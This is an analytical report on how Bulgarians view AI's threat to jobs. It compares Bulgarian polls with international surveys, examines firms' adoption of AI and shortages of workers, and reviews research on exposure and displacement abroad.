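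Bulgaria's participation in international surveys on AI is unconfirmed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered Greece, Hungary and Poland but not Bulgaria. Public First, a British research firm, questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries this year, and GZERO Media (2026) names Poland among those countries but not Bulgaria. Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years.

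Greece took part in both Pew's survey and Eurobarometer's, so its results can help compare Bulgaria with the countries Pew surveyed. In 2024, 80% of Greeks agreed with Eurobarometer's statement that more jobs would disappear than appear. In 2026, when Pew offered a choice of outcomes, 68% expected fewer jobs. If Trend's question resembled Eurobarometer's, and Pew's question would have lowered the Bulgarian figure about as much as the Greek one, Trend's 75% is equivalent to about 63% or 64% on Pew's scale. Bulgarians would then be slightly more worried than the British and Canadians and less worried than the Greeks. If Trend did offer alternatives, the 75% needs no adjustment, and Bulgaria would be level with South Korea and Australia. In both cases, Bulgaria would be far above the median of 46%.

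Much of that gap comes from people who said they didn't know. Among those who gave an opinion in Pew's median country, about two thirds expected fewer jobs (46 out of 46 + 13 + 9). This figure is approximate because the median for each answer may come from a different country. Still, it suggests that people in poorer countries are often less worried because they have no view yet, not because they are confident that AI will create work. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer jobs".

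American polls show how much such details matter within one country. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest of its annual surveys with Bentley University, 79% of adults said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, and 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Pew asked about 20 years instead of ten, which should, if anything, have raised its figure, but 14% of its respondents said they were not sure. Without them, Pew's figure would be 83%. An eight-point gap between Bulgaria and another country could therefore come entirely from how pollsters handle people without an opinion.

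| Population | Survey | What respondents could say | Expect losses or see a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Trend, October 2026 | unconfirmed | 75% |
| EU | Eurobarometer, spring 2024 | agree or disagree | 66% |
| Greece | Eurobarometer, spring 2024 | agree or disagree | 80% |
| Greece | Pew, 2026 | fewer, more, little difference, not sure | 68% |
| United States | Gallup, 2026 | fewer jobs, or alternatives such as more | 79% |
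| United States | Pew, June 2026 | fewer, more, little difference, not sure | 71% |
| Median of 37 countries | Pew, 2026 | fewer, more, little difference, not sure | 46% |

Attitudes to AI in general vary by region in a similar way. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries used in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, around 80% of people in China and Indonesia said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40% in the United States and Canada. The survey included Hungary and Poland but not Bulgaria. Bulgarians seem closer to Americans and Canadians in their views, since nearly twice as many saw problems in AI as saw opportunities in the Gallup International poll.

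An older population may be one reason. Novinite's *Over 40% of Bulgarians Express Worries About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the high level of concern in Myara's poll did not surprise sociologists, because Bulgaria's population is ageing. Age is a plausible explanation for general unease about AI but a weaker one for worry about jobs. In several of the countries Pew surveyed in 2026, people aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to expect job losses. Among Americans under 30, Gallup's figure rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

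### Fear for one's own job

The only Bulgarian figure on people's fears for their own jobs comes from the earlier Trend poll, in which 37% worried that AI could replace human labour in their field. The most comparable German figure comes from the AI Monitor 2026, a survey of more than 2,000 people in Germany by the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, 43% of respondents who knew a lot about AI believed that it could soon take over their work. The survey's mode (such as online or by phone) is unconfirmed.

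The 43% and 37% figures don't show that Germans are more worried than Bulgarians. The 43% applies only to the best-informed Germans, and the share was clearly lower among people who knew less, so the figure for all Germans must be below 43% and could well be below 37%. Trend asked its question in 2023, and the Darmstadt researchers found that worry had risen in every occupational group over the past year, so a 2023 figure for Germany might have been even lower.

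Young people in the West worry even less about the jobs they have now. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 18% to 31% of them, depending on the country, were worried about AI's effect on their current job, while 61% to 81% were not. More were worried about their future careers (40% to 49% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and 23% to 38% in western Europe). A 22-year-old law student who works as a waiter, for example, has little reason to worry about AI's effect on that job but may have good reason to worry about its effect on a legal career.

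Bulgaria's 37% looks high compared with those figures for current jobs, especially since people under 30 were the least worried group in the earlier Trend poll. But Trend asked about the respondent's "field of work", which is broader than a job. An experienced accountant might expect AI to replace junior accountants but feel safe in her own job. So Bulgarians may be more worried about their own work than western Europeans are, but the evidence is weak.

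### Comparing use with Romania and Czechia

In Romania, about 77% of AI users use it daily or several times a week, compared with a third of Bulgarians in Trend's survey. The Romanian figure comes from AtlasIntel's survey of 2,000 adults for the Edge Institute, conducted between 17 and 21 June 2026. Romania Insider reports that 26.2% of these users use AI daily and 50.7% several times a week. Trend measured frequency the same way, but the two figures still need several adjustments before they can be compared.

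First, the Romanian figure of 76.9% is a share of AI users, while Trend's is a share of all respondents. AtlasIntel found that 83% of Romanian adults used AI at all, so regular users made up about 64% of adults (0.83 × 76.9%). This reduces the gap between the two countries from 44 percentage points to 31.

Online recruitment and a broad definition of AI probably also inflated the Romanian figure. Eurostat's 18% for Romania in 2025 avoids both problems. If use in Romania doubled in 2026, as it did in Bulgaria, and 76.9% of users were regular ones, about 28% of Romanians would use AI at least several times a week. Applying the same 76.9% to NSI's 45.3% for Bulgaria gives 35%, which is close to what Trend found. On these assumptions, Bulgarians are slightly ahead of Romanians in regular use, not far behind them.

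The 28% is only a rough estimate, since Romanian use may have grown faster or slower than Bulgarian use. The way AtlasIntel's respondents understood AI may also matter more than how the company recruited them. AtlasIntel found that 15.4% of Romanian adults used AI at work, almost the same as NSI's 14.4% for Bulgaria, but the figures for personal use were 77.9% in Romania and 44.0% in Bulgaria. If online recruitment alone had inflated the Romanian results, the figure for work should look inflated too. A broad definition of AI would mainly raise personal use, because people come across AI in phone cameras, search engines and map apps.

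AtlasIntel's 15.4% also seems to conflict with another Romanian survey, mostly because the two figures have different bases. *A third of Romanian employees use AI weekly, survey says* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that 35% of Romanian employees use AI for work at least once a week, compared with a European average of 29%. These figures come from SD Worx, a human resources services company, which questioned 16,500 employees in 16 countries. AtlasIntel's figure is a share of all adults. If half of Romanian adults have a job, it is equivalent to about 31% of those in work.

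Czechs appear to use AI more than Bulgarians do. In CVVM's panel survey of March and April 2026, 51% of respondents used AI tools at least once a week. Trend's figure for regular users is stricter and excludes people who use AI only once a week. For Bulgaria to match Czechia, about one in six Bulgarians would have to be in that excluded group, which is possible but seems a lot. The Darmstadt figure and the Gallup results on jobs measure opinions, so they can't be compared with Trend's measure of use.

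| Survey | Share | Of whom | Match with "several times a week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, Bulgaria | about a third | all respondents | exact |
| AtlasIntel, Romania | 77% | AI users | close, but equals 64% of adults |
| CVVM, Czechia | 51% | all respondents | looser: at least once a week |
| SD Worx, Romania | 35% | employees | looser, and only use for work |

Bulgarians seem to use AI at work less than people in the rest of the EU. NSI's 14.4% equals about 24% of people with a job, if six in ten Bulgarians aged 16 to 74 have one. A year earlier, the figure for EU workers was already 30%, according to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). In August 2026, 44% of employed people in the eurozone used AI at work at least weekly, according to a European Central Bank survey reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains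 but fear job losses*. The survey probably didn't include Bulgaria, which adopted the euro only in January. Most Bulgarian workers who see a threat to jobs must therefore have formed that opinion without using AI at work.

Neither the Romanian nor the Czech survey has a known result on job losses. CVVM did ask Czechs how concerned they were about the development of AI, and 43% felt significant or enormous concern, almost the same as the 42% of Bulgarians who told Myara in 2025 that they were concerned. With mild concern included, the Czech figure is 87%. Myara offered only one level of concern, so it is unclear how many mildly concerned Bulgarians chose it.

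CVVM also asked Czechs how AI would affect their own lives in the coming years. 24% expected a positive effect, 22% a negative one and 43% a neutral one. So 46% expected AI to make their lives better or worse, while 76% of Trend's respondents expected it to change their life and work. The real difference is probably smaller, because Czechs who expected large changes, some good and some bad, could have answered "neutral".

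### Do people who know more about AI worry less?

The German survey found the opposite, that people who knew more about AI were more likely to think it could take over their work. Peter Buxmann, the professor who led the study, called this remarkable because people often blame fear of AI on a lack of information. He thought people who understand what AI can do also see more clearly how it could affect employment.

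Another possible explanation is that people who know a lot about AI tend to have the jobs AI can do. The Darmstadt researchers found that the type of work mattered more than the industry, and that people who produce text, analysis, reports, code or presentations were most at risk. A programmer, for example, learns about AI because it has entered her work, and she worries for the same reason. Learning about language models would not give a roofer any new reason to fear for his job.

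Pew's 37-country survey had similar results to the German one. People who had heard a lot about AI were more worried about its impact on jobs, and in many middle-income countries richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses. But much of the difference by income and education arose because poorer and less educated people more often said they were not sure. Suppose 40% of one group expects fewer jobs and 40% is unsure, while in a better educated group 58% expects fewer jobs and 10% is unsure. Among people with an opinion, 67% of the first group and 64% of the second expect fewer jobs, so the first group is slightly more pessimistic by this measure.

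In the United States, knowledge and worry have grown together. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by four points. Learning about AI may not have caused the added worry, since news of layoffs could have worried people who learned nothing. But the trend makes it harder to believe that familiarity alone will calm the public.

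Other surveys have found that people who know more about technology or use it more are less worried. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people with less education and people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Eurobarometer's survey, 79% of people who were aware of how their employer used digital technologies had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, compared with 46% of those who were not. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of job people had, because managers and employees of large firms were also more positive. In Alpha Research's survey in Bulgaria, the most active users of AI were the most hopeful about its benefits for humanity.

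The results don't conflict, because the two groups of surveys mostly asked about different things. Those that found less worry among informed people asked about AI in daily life, AI in the workplace or its consequences for humanity, while those that found more worry asked about jobs.

As Bulgarians learn more about AI, the share who see a threat to jobs could grow simply because more people have an opinion. In Myara's 2025 poll, about a quarter had no opinion on jobs. Of the rest, 72% expected losses, three points below Trend's 75%. Some of the increase between the two polls may have come from people who had no opinion in 2025 and have since formed views similar to everyone else's.

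## Does the evidence support the fear for jobs?

AI does not appear to have caused large job losses in Bulgaria so far, and researchers have not found them in countries that use it more. The evidence is better for a narrower fear, that firms will hire fewer young people for office and software work. Whether the 75% who see a threat to jobs are right depends mostly on what happens in the next few years, because Bulgarian firms have only just begun to use AI in large numbers.

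### Exposure and displacement

Estimates of AI's effect on work usually measure exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks AI could perform or change. Displacement means that employers cut jobs or hire fewer people because AI does the work. A translator who now corrects machine drafts is still employed, though her job is highly exposed. Displacement happens if her agency dismisses her or doesn't replace a colleague who retires.

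To estimate exposure, researchers split each occupation into tasks, often using O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They judge whether AI could do each task or speed it up considerably, and combine these judgments into a score for the occupation. Then they count the people who work in occupations that score above some cut-off.

An estimate of how many jobs are exposed to AI means little without its cut-off. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40% of the week entering invoices, 30% reconciling accounts and 30% dealing with clients. If AI could do the first two tasks, the job is 70% exposed. Suppose also that a country has 20 bookkeepers, 30 shop assistants whose work is 20% exposed and 50 drivers whose work is 10% exposed. A fifth of jobs count as exposed if the cut-off is 50%, and half do if it is 15%. The same data give an average exposure of 25% across all 100 workers.

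The best-known estimates come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which expects AI to affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies over time, 23% in low-income countries and 40% worldwide. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated these figures in Bangkok in October 2026, according to the newspaper Дума, and called the change a slow tsunami, "but still a tsunami". She added that the lower share doesn't put poor countries in a better position, because it partly reflects how little AI has reached their economies.

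The 40% and 60% go back to an IMF study from January 2024, *Gen-AI* by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues. They used an index that starts from 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, instead of tasks. In simplified form, it is:

exposure of an occupation = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

For each ability, A is how closely it matches what AI can do, L is the level the job requires, and I is its importance in the job. The score is a weighted average, so an occupation scores high if AI has the abilities that the job depends on most.

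The IMF economists then counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median occupation. The 60% means that six in ten workers in advanced economies have jobs in the more exposed half of all occupations. The figure is based on a ranking and is not a forecast of how many jobs will disappear. If AI became twice as good at everything, the order of occupations and the 60% would stay the same.

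They also scored each occupation for complementarity, which is how likely AI is to help workers rather than replace them. Jobs that involve serious decisions, responsibility for others or long training score high. Judges and data-entry clerks both work with text all day, but judges score higher because society is unlikely to let software sentence people. In advanced economies, about 27% of workers had jobs with high exposure and high complementarity. About 33% were at risk because their jobs had high exposure and low complementarity.

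IMF staff have since applied this method to single countries. For example, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Malta's Labor Market* (Gade, 2025) matched Maltese data on occupations with both measures. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market* (Renault) concluded that most people would benefit from AI but that a fifth of the workforce was at risk of displacement.

### Estimates for Bulgaria

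A comparable IMF figure for Bulgaria is unconfirmed. The 2024 study gave about 40% for emerging economies, where the IMF then placed Bulgaria, so the Bulgarian share of highly exposed jobs is probably between 40% and 60%. It may be nearer the bottom of that range, because Bulgarian work is less digital than work elsewhere in the EU. According to NSI's *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*, 44.8% of staff in Bulgarian firms with ten or more workers had internet access in 2025. The figures for early 2026 were about 65% in Latvia and 69% in Spain.

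CNTS's *Bulgaria's AI Labor Map* estimates the AI exposure of 2.93 million Bulgarian workers in more than 40 occupational groups, using a scoring system adapted from one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to CNTS's *How we calculate AI exposure*, jobs that score 1 to 3 depend on physical presence, manual skill, emotional intelligence or high-stakes decisions, while jobs that score 7 to 10 consist mainly of work with text, data, code or images. The Bulgarian average is 4.61, slightly below the US average of 4.9.

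CNTS found that 622,000 people, or 21% of workers, are in growing occupations that score at least 7 for exposure to AI. Accountants, IT specialists and clerks are among the main groups. This figure leaves out occupations that are shrinking or not growing, so the total for all highly exposed jobs must be at least as large. The scores are judgements that another team could have made differently. CNTS may also have a commercial interest in the subject, since it advertises a free check related to the EU's AI Act.

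The 21% for Bulgaria and the one-fifth at risk in Finland measure different things. Only Renault's figure, the Finnish one, takes account of whether AI would help or replace the worker. CNTS's second condition is that the occupation is growing, which is, if anything, a reason to worry less.

Occupations on the map that are more exposed to AI have tended to grow faster, with a correlation of +0.48 between exposure and growth. CNTS calls this strong, although exposure accounts for only about 23% of the differences in growth (the square of the correlation). If AI had already displaced large numbers of Bulgarian workers, the correlation should be weaker or negative, unless the data mostly describe the years before firms used AI.

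The risk is probably greater for women. Petrov (2025) used similar measures of exposure and complementarity to compare Bulgaria with Romania, Germany and India, and found that Bulgarian women were overrepresented in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, especially clerical and retail work. Women with higher incomes were better able to move into jobs that AI complements.

OpenAI, which sells AI and has an interest in calming fears about it, argues that many exposed jobs will survive. In *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, its researchers classified 2,609 occupations by the main reason a human has to do the work. The reason was physical for 49%, regulation or accountability for 28%, and the relationship with the customer or patient for 9%. They found no such reason for the other 14%. These percentages count job titles rather than workers, and a title can cover a dozen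 Bulgarians or, like office clerk, tens of thousands.

### How far Bulgarian firms use AI

AI can't directly displace many people in firms that don't use it. In 2026, 17.2% of Bulgarian firms used some form of AI, up from 8.5% a year earlier. Both figures come from NSI's annual survey, which leaves out the financial sector, ministries and the many businesses with fewer than ten workers.

BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI* gives earlier shares of 3.6% for 2023 and 6.5% for 2024. From 8.55% in 2025, the share more than doubled in 2026, rising by almost nine points. NSI's 2026 categories mention generating program code, which its 2025 release did not, so a slightly wider question may explain a small part of the rise.

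The table combines NSI's 2026 results, as reported by News.bg, with Eurostat data for 2025 from the BCCI AI Council's *The gap that keeps widening* (2026). The council advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry and campaigns for wider use of AI, but the data are official.

| Workers in the firm | Bulgaria, 2025 | Bulgaria, 2026 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 7.2% | 15.2% | 17.0% |
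| 50–249 | 13.3% | 24.3% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more | 26.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% |
| All with 10 or more | 8.5% | 17.2% | 20.0% |

Bulgarian firms of every size were still less likely to use AI than EU firms had been a year earlier, so the council is right that Bulgaria's many small firms don't explain the gap. The council also concludes that employees are ahead of their employers, because 22.5% of people used AI in 2025 and only 8.5% of firms did. That argument is weaker, because it compares a share of individuals with a share of firms, and nearly all the individuals who used AI did so privately.

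Bulgaria has nearly caught up with Latvia in the share of firms using AI, but Germany has pulled further ahead in percentage points. Latvia's share rose 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that Germany's share rose from 26% to 37% in 2026. In Spain, the share was 33.6% in early 2026, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026).

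AI use differs more between industries than between countries. In 2026, 66.2% of Bulgarian firms in telecommunications, programming and information services used AI, compared with 7.4% in construction. In 2025, the figures were 42.0% for the somewhat broader category of information and communication and 3.0% for construction.

A firm counts as an AI user whether it has automated its whole accounts department or has one employee who generates images for its Facebook page. In 2026, firms most often used AI to analyse written language (11.6% of all firms) and to generate images, video or sound (10.9%). Only 7.5% used it to automate workflows or support decisions, the use most likely to replace staff, though that share has about doubled from the 3.7% or so implied by NSI's 2025 figures. Among firms that used AI, 36.9% applied it to administration and management and 34.8% to marketing and sales.

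Firms' use of other technologies suggests that much of the new AI use is shallow. Slavova's *Изкуствен интелект, но реален недостиг на умения* (2026), written for the Institute for Market Economics (IME), a think tank in Sofia, reports that 28.1% of firms used software to manage their resources in 2026, compared with 26.6% in 2025, and 24.3% analysed data, compared with 27.1%. A firm can subscribe to a chatbot without putting its data in order, but it would need to do so before reorganising its work around AI, and the share of firms that analyse their data seems to have fallen slightly.

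Firms name lack of expertise as an obstacle more often than any other. In 2025, 72.7% mentioned it, 55.7% thought the costs were too high, 51.8% had incompatible equipment or software, and 50.3% were unsure of the legal consequences. Lack of expertise, incompatible systems, costs and worries about data protection were again the main obstacles in 2026, though the percentages for that year are unconfirmed.

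But NSI put this question only to firms that had considered AI and not adopted it, which made up 5.6% of non-users in 2025. The 72.7% of them that lacked expertise were therefore under 4% of all firms. The great majority of non-users had never considered AI, and such firms can adopt it quickly once a competitor or supplier draws their attention to it. This may have happened in 2026.

### A country short of workers

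Bulgarian employers mostly complain that they can't find staff. In a Eurobarometer survey covered by BNR's *Bulgaria faces EU's most severe labour shortage, survey shows* (2026), 40% of small and medium-sized Bulgarian firms said finding qualified staff was very difficult, the highest share in the EU, where the average was 24%. Another 18% found it rather difficult. Employers have an interest in stressing shortages, which strengthen their case for foreign labour and public training, but that applies in every country, so it can't easily explain why Bulgaria comes first.

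Unemployment figures support the same conclusion. NSI's average rate for 2024 was 4.2%, and in November 2025 the IMF (2025) described Bulgarian unemployment as at a record low. The rate for autumn 2026 is unconfirmed. The population has fallen from almost 9 million in the late 1980s to about 6.4 million, and each year more people reach retirement age than working age. OECD's *Skills*, a chapter on Bulgaria's training system, concludes that this decline worsens the country's skill shortages.

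When workers are scarce, AI can eliminate many jobs without anyone becoming unemployed. If the workforce shrank by 1% a year, employers could cut about 145,000 jobs over five years and still employ everyone who wanted to work. Slavova sees technology as a way to make up for missing staff and regrets that Bulgarian firms use so little of it. On this view, Bulgaria has too little AI, and a firm in Ruse that has spent a year looking for a bookkeeper, for example, could buy software instead without harming anyone.

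That reasoning assumes workers can move to where the shortages are. Economic.bg's *A Persistent Mismatch*, which covers another IME analysis, reports too few training places for critical professions in health care, social services and energy. The jobs most exposed to AI are in offices. A 52-year-old payroll clerk in Vidin can't become a nurse in Sofia without years of training and moving house, so Bulgaria could have unemployed clerks and a shortage of nurses at the same time.

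Retirement also creates openings in shrinking occupations, because someone has to replace the older workers, as Cedefop's *Skills forecast Bulgaria 2025* (2025) explains with the example of agriculture. An employer who wants fewer clerks can therefore let them retire without replacing them. The current clerks keep their jobs until then, but school-leavers and graduates can't get the jobs they leave.

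Only 52.7% of Bulgarians aged 20 to 29 had a job in 2025, compared with 65.6% in the EU, according to BNR's *Bulgaria has lowest share of employed young people in the EU* (2026). Adrian Nikolov of the IME attributes the gap to how Bulgarians move from education into work, with fewer of the part-time jobs and paid internships common elsewhere. AI can't be the main cause, since few firms used it in 2025. But if it removes routine junior tasks, young Bulgarians will find it even harder to get work.

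At the end of 2025, Georgi Parvanov, a board member of two Bulgarian associations for human resources and employment businesses, saw no shift in the labour market due to AI. He expected one in 2026 or 2027, beginning with repetitive administrative jobs, according to BNR's *AI impact on Bulgaria's labour market remains limited* (2025). Parvanov is an interested party, but low unemployment and low use of AI at the time support his description. His forecast is harder to check because the months needed to test it have only just passed.

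### Software, outsourcing and customer support

In Bulgaria's most exposed industry, companies in Sofia, Plovdiv and Varna write software, keep accounts and answer customers' calls, largely for clients in western Europe and the United States. CNTS gives IT work an exposure score of 8 out of 10 and counts 77,000 people in it, about 2.6% of all workers, with growth of 11% a year. An industry that was already losing jobs to AI on balance would not grow that fast. However, an annual average can hide a recent downturn, and the 2026 figures for vacancies and employment in software and customer support are unconfirmed.

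Most of what is known about 2026 comes from industry representatives. In late October, Yordan Ginev, chair of the outsourcing and technology association AIBEST, said 8% of Bulgarian firms had "real" AI, according to Investor.bg's *Само 8% от компаниите у нас са внедрили истински изкуствен интелект*. This is less than half NSI's figure for 2026 and close to its figure for 2025, so he may have used the older data or a stricter definition. AIBEST's members sell technology services, so they have a reason to present other firms as backward.

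Ginev also advised Bulgaria to concentrate on high technology, where AI has difficulty replacing experts. This advice is more informative than the 8% because it implies that AI can replace people in the simpler work that many outsourcing centres relied on to grow. As an interested party, Ginev has little to gain from admitting that.

Others in the industry have made similar remarks. Stanislav Ovcharov, who runs the software company Avenga in Bulgaria, told Investor.bg that AI had changed the demand for specialists, and that newly sought-after roles included AI engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Iliya Krastev, chair of the IT association BRAIT, warned Economic.bg in October that Bulgaria could start to lose companies as well as miss new investment. Such warnings are partly lobbying, and although they suggest that the industry is nervous, they don't show how many jobs it has lost.

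Bulgarian statistics on AI use can't measure the main risk to these jobs, because the client often decides whether to automate. If a German retailer installs a chatbot that handles most customer questions, it may end its contract with a call centre in Plovdiv that has never used AI. The share of German firms using AI (37%) therefore matters more to that call centre than the share of Bulgarian firms using it (17.2%).

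Low wages give Bulgarian jobs some protection. Suppose a support agent costs a client €45,000 a year in Munich and €20,000 in Sofia, and software that does the same work costs €12,000. The client saves €33,000 by replacing the agent in Munich and only €8,000 by replacing the one in Sofia, so it will probably start in Munich. It might also move the remaining difficult cases to Sofia. But the client would still save money by replacing the agent in Sofia, and would save more as software gets cheaper and Bulgarian wages rise.

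Demand for software could also grow if it becomes cheaper. OpenAI's framework estimates how demand for an occupation's output would respond to a 10% fall in price, and suggests that digital, discretionary and project-based work could expand. A Bulgarian hotel that could never afford its own booking system might order one at half the price. But if AI doubles what each programmer produces, employment will fall unless customers buy at least twice as much software. Such growth is implausible in customer support, because a bank's customers won't call twice as often just because their calls are cheaper to answer.

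### What researchers have found abroad

The most influential evidence of displacement is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. By July 2025, employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

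The 13% comes from comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affects both kinds of job alike, such as a rise in interest rates. It doesn't remove shocks to particular occupations, such as a drop in hiring after American technology companies took on far too many young programmers during the pandemic. But the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computing jobs. They also found the decline mainly where people use AI to automate work, and much less where people use it as an aid. Over-hiring during the pandemic would not obviously produce that difference.

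Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar result with other data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They studied CVs and job advertisements covering about 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Six quarters after adoption, junior employment in these firms was nearly 8% lower relative to other firms, while senior employment was not. The adopters had mostly stopped hiring juniors and dismissed few. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the cause is less certain.

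In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount for people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots as for those that had not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour a week.

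These results can all be correct. The Danish survey followed people who already had jobs, so it missed people whom firms never hired, the group in which the American effects appear. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, became common in offices. Finding no effect from chatbots in 2024 is therefore only weak evidence about how agents affect jobs in 2026.

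Research published so far in 2026 fits this pattern. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues examined more than 12,000 European firms. To separate the effect of AI from the general success of firms that adopt it, they predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They found that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no fall in employment in the short run. This is probably the best single study for judging AI's effect on jobs in Bulgaria, because it covers the EU and measures employment across whole firms. However, a firm's total employment can stay the same while it replaces junior workers with senior ones.

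In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the American workers most exposed to AI, but they found some signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, so it is an interested party. The credit insurer Coface reviewed such research in 2026 and also concluded that AI's effects do not show up in aggregate labour statistics and are clearest among young workers in exposed jobs.

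Georgieva went further in October. She cited IMF research on the United States and said that routine jobs are already declining, while jobs that require AI skills pay better and make up about 10% of the total. Low-paid work in construction, data centres and services is growing. She said young people are particularly at risk because they usually learn a profession by doing its routine tasks. Дума doesn't report how large the decline is or how the researchers separated AI from other causes.

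### Could Bulgaria still lose many jobs?

An effect as strong as the one in the American payroll data would barely show in Bulgarian unemployment. If 7% of the 622,000 people in growing, highly exposed jobs are aged 22 to 25, and employment in that group fell by 13%, Bulgaria would lose about 5,700 jobs, or 0.2% of the total. Record low unemployment is therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but it does almost nothing to rule out fewer openings for graduates. Detecting a drop in those openings would require NSI or the employment agency to publish hiring figures by age and occupation.

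Losses in outsourcing could be larger and more sudden, because a client can close a centre of several hundred people with one decision. If a quarter of the 77,000 IT jobs disappeared, about 19,000 people would lose their work. That is under 1% of all workers, but IT jobs are among the best paid in the country, so shops, landlords and the state would also lose income. Georgieva urged governments to prepare for lost revenue, since much of what they collect comes from taxes on labour.

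Faster adoption in Bulgaria would matter more for clerks and accountants. Mediapool's *AI спестява в български компании по един месец работа на служител за година* (2026) reports that AI saves Bulgarian companies that use it a month of work per employee each year. The basis for this figure is unclear, and it is nearly three times the saving that Humlum and Vestergaard measured. If it is correct, a firm with 12 office workers gains the equivalent of one more worker. It could dismiss someone, take on more customers, or shorten everyone's hours. Most owners would presumably take on more customers, because staff are so hard to find, though they might choose differently in a recession.

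So the evidence is against the belief that AI has already taken a large number of Bulgarian jobs. Most of Trend's respondents probably didn't believe that, because a threat is something that may happen, and 76% of the sample expected AI to change their life and work within five years. Data from 2025 and 2026 can't refute a belief about what will happen by 2031.

They can at least show whether the belief is reasonable. The share of Bulgarian firms that use AI will pass 60% by 2031 if it keeps rising by almost nine points a year, or reach nearly 70% in 2028 if it keeps doubling. Either way, most workplaces with ten or more staff would use AI within the five years that Trend asked about, and by then AI will be able to do more than it can now. Georgieva, whose staff produce the most widely quoted estimates, admitted that nobody can predict exactly what the labour market will look like in five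 years.
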